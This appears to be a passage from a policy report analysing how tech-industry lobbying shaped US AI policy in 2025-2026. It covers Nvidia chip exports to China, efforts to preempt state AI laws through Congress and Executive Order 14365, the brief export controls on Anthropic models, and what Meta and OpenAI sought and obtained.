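The Pentagon has identified all four companies as having ties to the Chinese military. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) points out that the Pentagon added some approved buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. BIS therefore did not necessarily ignore the designation.

BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips companies requested, which doesn't suggest that Nvidia could get whatever it wanted. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. Nvidia says review and licensing took more than half a year and approvals came with strict conditions. Both accounts could be true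 if the applications stalled and Kessler then sped them up.

The records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that "very few" had reached China and called the quantity "trivial". Washington and Beijing both contributed to the delay. Chinese customs officials initially blocked the H200 in early 2026, and Beijing has been trying to get its technology companies to use more domestic chips.

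Sales then picked up briefly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third fiscal quarter, which ended in October 2026, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Deccan Chronicle. That was less than a third of the H20 sales Nvidia had expected to lose in a single quarter of 2025. On November 17, less than a year after obtaining the policy it had lobbied for, the company said it was no longer shipping these chips to China and was not forecasting any more licensed sales.

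### Washington tightens the rules again

US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted Nvidia chips to China.

The controversy drew attention to a gap in the controls. A Chinese company that couldn't buy Blackwell chips could rent time on them in a data center in another country, without any chip crossing the Chinese border. BIS closed much of that gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, it does three main things:

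- It requires a license for advanced chips that a supplier knows will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or owned by Chinese parents. The threshold is 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H200s.
- It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying American companies are exempt.
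- It formally rescinds most of the diffusion rule.

Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The rule gave Nvidia the formal repeal it had wanted since early 2025 but brought back license requirements in several countries where the company had been selling freely.

BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which was unusual because BIS is the agency responsible for export controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed. The new restrictions came even though Nvidia had spent more than $1 million on lobbying in every quarter since mid-2025 and Trump still supported Huang personally. Huang testified that the president had called him twice during his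 absence from the company.

But Nvidia kept part of what it had won. The day after the rule took effect, Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older chips needed no further limits. The administration has not revoked the January 2026 rule, and BIS can still license H200 sales.

Congress is considering whether to go further. In July 2026, Banks got a new bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate's version of the 2027 defense bill (WBIW, 2026, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*). Beijing denounced the proposed chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027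 National Defense Authorization*).

The last obstacle to including the chip measures was Scott, whose committee oversees export controls. He signaled his support for the first time on December 3, the day of Huang's hearing (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal describes three bills that congressional leaders plan to include:

- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It also covers remote access.
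- **The Chip Security Act** would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sold abroad.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, including machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Negotiators softened it so that companies could still service restricted machines in China with US permission.

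Huang told the committee he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer that would divert them. The company has begun to accept some of the oversight Congress wants. On November 30, it said foreign companies that buy its chips to rent out computing power would have to install software that can track the chips.

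The defense bill had not become law as of December 4, 2026. Its ban on Blackwell sales would change little immediately, since the administration already doesn't allow them. But it would take the decision away from the president for at least 18 months, so Huang could no longer get permission by persuading Trump.

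## The attempt to limit state AI laws and the federal controls that followed

Trump could loosen the chip rules on his own authority, but overriding state AI laws, which the technology industry also wanted, required Congress or the courts. Congress rejected the idea twice in 2025. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order that pursued the same goal by much weaker means. Six months later, his administration tightened federal control of AI by cutting off foreign access to two new models from Anthropic.

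### Why companies wanted a single federal rule

States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, according to figures from the tracking firm Multistate.ai reported by S&P Global. Companies worried most about laws governing how businesses use AI and how developers build it. Colorado's 2024 law against "algorithmic discrimination" was the broadest law on business use. It covers AI used in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and insurance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. In 2025, California and New York passed laws requiring developers of the largest models to have plans for preventing catastrophes.

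A company normally offers the same model in every state, so the strictest state can set the rules for the whole country. Two members of Congress warned in a letter that New York's RAISE Act would make the state a "de facto national regulator". Many mild laws can also be expensive together, because lawyers have to check the definitions, deadlines and reporting rules in each. Companies say these fixed costs hurt startups most. That argument is weak for laws on advanced models, such as California's, which puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

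In written comments to the White House in March 2025, Google, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI each favored federal over state regulation of AI models. In June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to stop states from regulating AI for a decade. The comments and the Financial Times report are better evidence of what the companies wanted than their lobbying disclosures, which don't have to state a position.

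Anthropic disagreed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times that a ten-year moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument" and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. The industry was divided, but the companies that spent the most on lobbying were largely on one side.

Much of the dispute was over what would replace the state laws. Companies talked about one national standard, but the 2025 moratorium didn't contain one. It would have suspended state rules while Congress decided whether to write its own, which might have taken years. In May 2025, 40 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium. They listed laws it would stop them from enforcing, including some on deceptive election videos and AI-generated explicit images.

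### The moratorium in Congress

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium to Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, so a single vote changed from yes to no would have defeated it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who voted yes, later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no.

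Supporters put the ban in a budget reconciliation bill because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes. But everything in a reconciliation bill has to affect federal spending or revenue, which a ban on enforcing state AI laws doesn't do by itself. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the chairman of the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of receiving federal broadband money. He later narrowed the condition to a new $500 million fund, so a state could have kept its AI laws by giving up its share.

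At the end of June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed on a milder version. It would have lasted five years and spared laws on children's safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses, unless those laws placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Opponents said companies could use that phrase to challenge almost any law. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day and, with Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, proposed removing the provision. In the early hours of July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against.

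The vote margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed, and other supporters had little reason to defend a lost cause. The vote does show that no version had enough support to be worth a public fight.

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defense bill. Trump publicly called for a single federal standard and suggested the defense bill as one way to pass it. State officials objected again, as did some Republicans in Congress. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said supporters would look for another bill.

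### Why Congress refused and Trump acted

Meta and OpenAI together spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2025, which ended the day before the Senate rejected the moratorium, than in the second half, when Trump signed the order. Meta's spending fell from about $14.0 million to $12.3 million, while OpenAI's rose from $1.18 million to $1.81 million. These sums cover every subject the companies lobbied on, so they don't show how much went to preemption, but they make it hard to argue that extra spending brought about the order.

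The rules of Congress explain more. A new provision has to survive committees, floor votes and negotiations between the two chambers, and opponents need to stop it only once. Congress left both the GAIN AI Act and preemption out of the 2025 defense bill, which gave Nvidia the exclusion it wanted but defeated the industry's attempt to add preemption.

Republican legislators also faced opposition from Republicans in their own states. Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders in June to drop the moratorium, and many states with Republican legislatures had AI laws. Trump's support and the threat of campaign spending by Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network, weren't enough to get preemption into the defense bill. Since even the president couldn't persuade his own party, the companies' failure to do so is weak evidence about the power of lobbying in general.

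Trump could sign an order without the support of any of these people. He also had David Sacks, who opposed state regulation, working in the White House. News organizations obtained a draft of the order in November, while Congress was still negotiating the defense bill, so his staff had prepared an alternative before Congress finally refused to limit state laws. The order required no vote and no new money, and it left the hard legal questions to the courts.

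### What the December 2025 order says

Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), opens with three complaints about state laws. The first is that 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups", which is close to what Sam Altman had told Cruz at a hearing. The second is that states make companies "embed ideological bias" in their models, and the order singles out Colorado. This second complaint reflects the administration's own campaign against diversity programs more than anything Meta or OpenAI had emphasized. The third is that some states regulate beyond their borders.

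The table lists the order's main instructions to federal agencies and the latest public information on each, mostly from spring and summer 2026.

| Instruction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney general creates a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | The Justice Department supported xAI's lawsuits against Colorado and Minnesota |
| The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Overdue in late April |
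| The Commerce Department makes states on the list ineligible for some broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Overdue in late April |
| Agencies consider attaching similar conditions to other grants | None | No sign of withheld money by mid-June |
| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when federal law overrides state laws that alter AI models' "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 | A proposal, open for comment until July 31 |
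| The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | Can't fall due until the list exists |
| White House advisers recommend a law that preempts state laws | None | A four-page framework in March |

None of these instructions suspends a state law. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, but a president can't create that conflict just by announcing a policy. The law firm ZwillGen wrote a week after the signing, in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) criticized major news outlets for reporting that Trump had blocked the states. Issue One made a similar mistake when it called the order a moratorium. The order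 itself calls for Congress to set a national standard and says agencies must act "consistent with applicable law".

The order's exemptions apply only to its recommendation to Congress, which says that the proposed federal law should not override state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or the state's own use of AI. The order does not prevent the task force from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from putting one on its list, although the White House has said it won't target laws that protect children.

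The order's legal arguments are uncertain. One is that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales that mostly affected farmers in other states, which suggests that a law's effects outside the state aren't enough to invalidate it. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) notes that the order also lets the task force sue on any other ground the attorney general thinks valid.

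### Two lawsuits from the same company

The first test came in Colorado, where Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued on April 9, 2026, to stop the state's AI discrimination law. Later that month, the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side, in the administration's first court action against a state AI law. The department argued that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it requires companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes but exempts algorithms designed to promote diversity. A victory on that ground would not help companies much against state laws on chatbots or catastrophic risks.

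It isn't clear that the department joined because of the executive order. Its announcement mentions neither the order nor the task force. Axios asked whether the case was part of that effort and got no answer (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

No judge has decided whether the Colorado law is constitutional. Within days of the department's intervention, xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked to pause the case because legislators might change the law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) agreed on April 27. Under its order, xAI has 28 days to seek an injunction once the state adopts rules for the law or its replacement. In May, Colorado revised its requirements for companies that use AI in areas such as employment.

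Federal pressure may have contributed to the revision, but legislators could well have weakened the law without it. Governor Jared Polis had voiced reservations when he signed the law in 2024, and legislators had postponed it in 2025, before Trump's order.

In the second case, xAI, which makes the image generator Grok Imagine, challenged a Minnesota law that took effect on August 1, 2026. The law prohibits companies from letting users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic nude image. xAI argued that this restricts free speech, and the Justice Department supported the company in court (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4, District Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. He wrote that the state had passed it "democratically and nearly unanimously" to protect the public from an undisputed harm (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk’s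 company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*). He also found that xAI had waited too long to ask for emergency help.

A federal appeals court disagreed on October 2 and put the law on hold while the case continues (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). The administration can therefore cite a suspended state AI law, though xAI requested the suspension and the court has not ruled on whether the law is constitutional. The case is also hard to reconcile with the promise to leave child protection alone. Minnesota says it passed the ban to combat a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material made with products such as Grok Imagine. xAI says its tool has rigorous protections against such images.

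Both cases helped xAI, which is owned by Elon Musk, Trump's largest donor in the technology industry. Critics can reasonably see this as a favor to Musk, but xAI had already sued in both states, and joining an existing lawsuit is easier than starting a new one. Either way, the $109 million in lobbying played little part, because Musk's influence came mainly from election spending and his personal relationship with Trump.

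### Missed deadlines and new state laws

The rest of the order has moved slowly. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported on April 24 that the Commerce list, the broadband conditions and the FTC statement were more than a month late. Agencies had little time to write policies that could survive in court. In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), the Associated Press reported in mid-June that the White House had given no sign of carrying out its threats to go to court or withhold money. That overlooks the Colorado case, but withholding money was potentially the more powerful threat.

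The order targets what remains of the $42.45 billion broadband program after states have paid to build networks. According to Lawfare, the administration's apparent legal theory is that the Commerce Department can consider a state's AI policy when it decides whether a proposed use of the money serves the public interest. Congress created the program in 2021 to expand internet access and attached no condition about AI, so a state that lost money would have a good argument in court. Republican states could lose money too. About 160 state legislators from both parties asked the department to release the remaining funds, according to Telecompetitor.

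The FTC's proposal relies on a more unusual argument. Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices, and the FTC reasons that a company deceives its customers if it alters a model's truthful answers to comply with a state law, so federal law must override the state's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2026), replied that obeying a consumer protection law isn't deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws in this way. The proposal could also expose AI companies to accusations of political bias. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains that the FTC would pursue companies that secretly steer their models' answers toward ideological goals.

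States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans sponsored some of them. By mid-June, Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon had passed limits on how chatbots may interact with people, especially children. The Illinois legislature almost unanimously approved a bill that goes further than the California and New York laws, because it would require an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own safety policies. When the Associated Press asked its sponsor, state senator Mary Edly-Allen, about Trump's threat, she said Illinois is "pretty independent."

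The order may still have discouraged legislators from introducing some bills, but there is no way to count them. The White House has also called legislators in Republican states to get AI bills changed, an approach that Axios likened to whack-a-mole. State legislators have retreated from broad bills on AI bias toward narrower ones. The Associated Press attributes that retreat mainly to governors who vetoed or otherwise derailed the broad bills because they thought them too hard on the industry. Companies also lobby governors, and any record of that spending would be in state filings.

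### Preemption comes back with conditions

In Congress, supporters of preemption began offering more federal regulation in exchange. The framework the White House sent Congress in March 2026 mostly listed priorities, including protections for children, free speech and intellectual property. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a far more detailed draft bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

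The 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it, House Democrats rejected it within hours, and prominent Republicans criticized it.

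By September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft bill that would override state AI laws but also place new controls on AI companies. It would give them a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The House's moratorium of May 2025 would have required nothing of the companies in return.

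On September 24, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general also urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). Five days later, Charles (2026) reported in *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws* that US Attorney General Todd Blanche opposed new AI laws because he thought existing ones were enough. "We don't need it," he said. His position was hard to reconcile with the White House's own request for legislation.

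Members of both chambers have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026), but Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI rules by early December 2026. The Democrats who take control in January will probably demand at least as much in return for preemption as the Senate draft offered, so a company that lobbied for "one federal standard" in 2025 may have reason to prefer the current patchwork of state laws.

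### The government restricts AI models

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. By June 13, the Commerce Department had prohibited the company from giving foreigners access to them. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic had to shut the models down. The export limit affected Americans too, probably because an online service can't easily tell which users are foreign.

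The department used the same kind of legal power it uses for Nvidia's chips, but applying it to a commercial AI model already on the market was new. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, discussed the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Only weeks earlier, the White House had publicly rejected Kevin Hassett's suggestion to license AI models, and Trump had postponed even an order on voluntary testing.

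The restrictions, which let the federal government decide who could use a leading AI model, lasted less than three weeks. On June 26, the government let some American companies use Mythos 5 (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns with Anthropic (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

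OpenAI also delayed general access to a new model, giving it a limited release on June 26, the same day that some companies regained access to Mythos 5. The delay is weaker evidence of federal control than the order to Anthropic, because AI companies also stage releases for their own safety or business reasons.

The administration's later steps have mostly been voluntary or aimed at people who misuse AI. The safety accord that executives signed with Trump in September has no penalties. In November, the Justice Department set up a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI and to work with a new White House body called the Super Intelligence Force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Trump's December 2025 order had told the same department to create a task force to fight state AI regulations, which states said were meant to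 prevent the harms the new task force targets.

### What this means for the three explanations

The order on state laws came after a long and expensive campaign, as one would expect if the companies had bought the policy. But their main target was Congress, where they lost, and Trump's substitute was slow and legally doubtful. The limits of his power may explain the order's legal weakness, but they don't explain the missed deadlines at agencies he controls.

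The June controls are also hard to square with the idea that lobbying money bought policy, since Anthropic was spending more on lobbying than ever when the Commerce Department imposed them. Critics might reply that the administration was punishing Anthropic for giving far less to the inauguration than several rivals did and for funding groups that wanted stronger AI rules. But then it is hard to see why the administration lifted the controls within weeks. The reported security flaws are a simpler explanation, especially since the controls ended after a review of those flaws.

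Trump's agenda explains the action against state laws well. In his first week in office, he had promised to remove barriers to AI, and the Justice Department attacked Colorado's law for promoting diversity, an issue that mattered more to the administration than to most of the companies. The agenda explains the June controls less well, because they held back an American company in the race that Trump wanted the country to win. Supporters of this explanation can say that the agenda always included national security. But if "American dominance" can justify both freeing AI companies and shutting down their products, it doesn't help much in predicting what the government will do next.

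The end of the controls looks like a bargain, since the government imposed a harsh restriction, talked to the company, and relaxed it in stages. The December order looks different because it does not take a single call or dinner to explain why Trump signed it. The companies had publicly sought preemption for most of a year, he had endorsed it, and a draft had circulated for weeks.

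## What Meta and OpenAI asked for and what they received

Meta and OpenAI both wanted relief from state AI laws. Meta also wanted protection from foreign taxes and regulators, and an end to the Federal Trade Commission's attempt to break it up. OpenAI also wanted faster construction of data centers, a secure right to train its models on copyrighted work, and federal help with financing. Both companies benefited from several decisions in 2025, but they shared most of those benefits with competitors, and each also lost on something important.

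### Meta's requests

Meta says its lobbying disclosures cover subjects such as data privacy, competition, youth safety and AI. The disclosures rarely show which outcome the company wanted, so the table also draws on its public statements and news reports.

| Subject | What Meta sought | Outcome | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign digital taxes | US pressure on the countries that impose them | Canada dropped its tax, but more than a dozen countries have imposed one | June 2025 to June 2026 |
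| European technology rules | US help in resisting them | The European Union fined Meta €200 million. Trump later announced a trade investigation | April 2025; July 2026 |
| Corporate tax | Not stated in its reports | Congress restored immediate deductions for domestic research | July 2025 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Passage | Became law | May 2025 |
| Kids Online Safety Act and STOP CSAM Act | Not stated in its reports | Neither became law in 2025 | 2025 |
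| Antitrust case | A settlement that let it keep Instagram and WhatsApp | The government refused. Meta won in court, and the government appealed | April 2025 to October 2026 |
| 2020 privacy settlement | Oversight by a court instead of the Federal Trade Commission | Still in dispute | November 2026 |

### Digital taxes and European rules

A digital services tax applies to a company's revenue from activities such as online advertising, whereas an ordinary corporate tax applies to profit. At 3 percent, a company with $1 billion in covered revenue owes $30 million even if it made no profit in the country imposing the tax. These taxes typically reach only the largest companies, such as Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026).

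Meta names the taxes in lobbying reports filed with the U.S. Senate. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg made a broader appeal, saying Meta would work with Trump to push back on governments that were "going after American companies."

The next month, Trump told his trade officials to consider new investigations of digital taxes. Such investigations can lead to tariffs. In June, he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital tax. Canada abandoned the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. This is probably the clearest benefit Meta got from the administration in 2025, because a foreign government gave up revenue under direct American pressure.

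But Trump had opposed these taxes long before that. His first administration began investigating France's tax in 2019, and the Biden administration challenged Canada's. Canada's retreat also benefited Alphabet, Amazon and every other American company that would have owed the tax, whether or not it lobbied.

In June 2026, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital tax on American companies. He may have trouble carrying out the threat. The Supreme Court struck down his "reciprocal" tariffs in February, and the law he used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days.

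Meta has gained less from the administration's opposition to European regulation. The EU's Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest platforms use data and treat competitors, and its Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta under the Digital Markets Act for making users choose between paying for its services and accepting personalized advertising.

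Fifteen months later, US lawmakers asked Trump to investigate both laws under Section 301, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* reported that Trump announced an investigation within days and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. In November, his trade office announced findings against 14 economies, but those concerned excess manufacturing capacity, not technology rules (USTR, 2026).

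### The tax deduction for research

Starting in 2022, American companies had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years. A company that spent $10 billion on research could deduct only $1 billion of it in the first year. At the 21 percent corporate rate, it would pay about $1.9 billion more in tax that year and recover that amount through later deductions. The tax law that Trump signed in July 2025 again let companies deduct the full cost immediately.

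Meta had a lot to gain because it employs thousands of engineers. Minkin wrote in *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* that the company was "set to benefit heavily" from the law's tax breaks. Meta told investors in October 2025 that it expected to pay significantly less federal tax in cash, although the law also led it to record a one-time accounting charge of nearly $16 billion.

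Meta's lobbying is a poor explanation for the change. The tax entry in its reports lists digital taxes, "corporate tax issues" and international tax policy, but not research costs. The House had already voted 357 to 70 to restore the deduction in January 2024, before the bill stalled in the Senate. Manufacturers, drug companies and small software firms also wanted the deduction, and companies without lobbyists received the same one.

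### Children's online safety

Issue One argues that technology companies' lobbying "hindered commonsense protections for kids online." Legis1 found that Meta reported lobbying in late 2025 on the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take steps to protect minors, and the STOP CSAM Act, which targets child sexual abuse material.

Neither bill became law that year, which is consistent with Issue One's argument. But the Kids Online Safety Act had already failed once before the record lobbying of 2025. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not pass it. Meta's lobbying may have helped keep the bill from becoming law, but the American Civil Liberties Union and other free speech groups also opposed it because they feared that platforms would remove lawful material.

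Technology companies also lobby against each other over who should check users' ages, so one side has to lose however much the industry spends in total. Meta wants app stores to do it, which would put the burden on Apple and Google. Axios noted that Apple lobbied on both children's safety and app store bills in late 2025.

Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request. Legis1 reports that Meta lobbied on the bill in early 2025, as did Snap, Epic Games and the National Fraternal Order of Police. Meta publicly supported the bill, so its passage wasn't a defeat for the company. Melania Trump championed it, and it would probably have passed without Meta's support.

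### The government kept suing Meta

The antitrust case is harder to reconcile with the idea that Meta bought favorable treatment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta in December 2020, near the end of Trump's first term, accusing it of maintaining an illegal monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp before they could become serious competitors. If the FTC won, it could ask the court to make Meta sell both.

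Before the April 2025 trial, Meta had donated to Trump's inauguration and agreed to settle his lawsuit against it. Zuckerberg offered the FTC $450 million in late March, against the $30 billion it had demanded, and led a "frenzied lobbying effort" to avoid the trial, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Bloomberg Government's *Zuckerberg Defends Strategy Behind Instagram, WhatsApp Deals*. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson did not find the offer credible. He wanted at least $18 billion and a binding agreement on Meta's conduct, and Meta raised its offer to almost $1 billion, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

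Zuckerberg had access to Trump and a specific request, and Trump seemed open to a deal at times. But Ferguson and other senior antitrust officials, who also had access to the president, urged him to let the trial go ahead, and he did.

Meta then won its case on November 18, 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that the company did not hold a monopoly (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta prevails in historic FTC antitrust case*). The ruling can't have been a favor from the administration, since its own lawyers were on the losing side. Trump had also called for Boasberg's impeachment earlier that year over an unrelated immigration case.

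The FTC announced on January 20, 2026 that it would appeal the ruling, although accepting it would have been an easy way for the administration to help Meta. The lobbying reports that completed Meta's record year were due the same day. "Our position has not changed," FTC spokesman Joe Simonson said, according to AFP's *US regulator appeals Meta's court victory in monopoly case* (2026).

Matt Stoller, research director of the anti-monopoly American Economic Liberties Project, hoped in *FTC Appeal in Meta Case Should Serve to Uphold Antitrust Law* (2026) that the appeal was not "simply an attempt to extort concessions from Meta." An open case gives the administration leverage over the company, but the FTC has given no sign of dropping the case in exchange for concessions and has continued to argue it for most of a year.

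The appeal depends largely on which companies compete with Meta. The FTC says Meta dominates "personal social networking", meaning apps people use to keep up with friends and family. Meta replied in August 2026 that friends' posts make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's feed and 5 percent of Instagram's (MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026)). If people mostly watch videos from strangers, TikTok and YouTube are competitors and Meta's share of the market is much smaller.

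The US Chamber of Commerce, which spends far more on lobbying than Meta, supported the company in court, as Law360 reported in *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*. In October, the FTC was still urging the appeals court to revive its antitrust case against Meta, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

Google also still faces the government's antitrust case over its search monopoly, although it too donated to Trump's inauguration and settled a lawsuit with him. Google and the Justice Department have both appealed parts of the outcome and asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

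### OpenAI's requests

OpenAI explained what it wanted in much more detail than its lobbying reports require. After Trump ordered his staff to write a national AI plan, the White House asked the public for ideas. OpenAI submitted its proposals on March 13 (Lehane, 2025), and the administration published the plan in July.

| Request | Date of request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI companies' ability to train on copyrighted works | March 2025 | No copyright section in the July 2025 plan |
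| Shield companies that join a voluntary federal program from some state AI laws | March 2025 | The plan proposed limiting some federal funds to states with burdensome AI rules. Trump's December 2025 order went further, but Congress had not overridden state laws by December 2026 |
| Keep the AI Diffusion Rule's three groups of countries, with more countries in the top group | March 2025 | The administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 and rescinded most of it in November 2026 |
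| Keep strict controls on chip exports to China | March 2025 | Trump eased them in July and December 2025 |
| Speed up permits for AI infrastructure | March 2025 | Executive order in July 2025 |
| Support the financing of AI infrastructure | March 2025 | The same order called for financial support but provided no new money |
| Increase the government's use of AI | March 2025 | Included in the plan. OpenAI won a $200 million Pentagon contract in June 2025 |
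| Extend a chip-manufacturing tax credit to AI data centers | October 2025 | Congress did not extend it in 2025 |

### What the AI Action Plan included

OpenAI argued that training a model on copyrighted work is fair use, a legal doctrine that allows some uses of protected works without permission. Lehane wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can use any data they like and American companies cannot. OpenAI asked the government to monitor lawsuits over training and intervene when important principles were at stake. It also wanted help stopping other countries from imposing stricter rules on American companies.

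The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has no section on copyright. When Trump presented the plan, he said AI developers couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book their models learned from. His remark supported OpenAI's position, but a speech doesn't change copyright law or bind the courts. ETCentric's *OpenAI and Google Press for Relief on Copyright, State Laws* (2025) reports that Google had asked for much the same thing. Google didn't get a copyright section either, though it spent over four times as much on lobbying as OpenAI.

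OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily share information about their models with the federal government in return for protection from state rules on the security of advanced models. It acknowledged in a footnote that this would take an act of Congress. The plan supported OpenAI's complaint about state laws but did not include the legal protection it had proposed. Instead, the plan recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, and it said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws.

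The plan matched OpenAI's submission most closely on the government's own use of AI. OpenAI had complained that federal security approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector, and had asked for faster purchasing. The White House recommended giving advanced language models to every federal employee whose work could benefit and making it easier for agencies to choose among products. It also recommended that the government buy only from developers whose models are free of "top-down ideological bias," a condition OpenAI had not requested.

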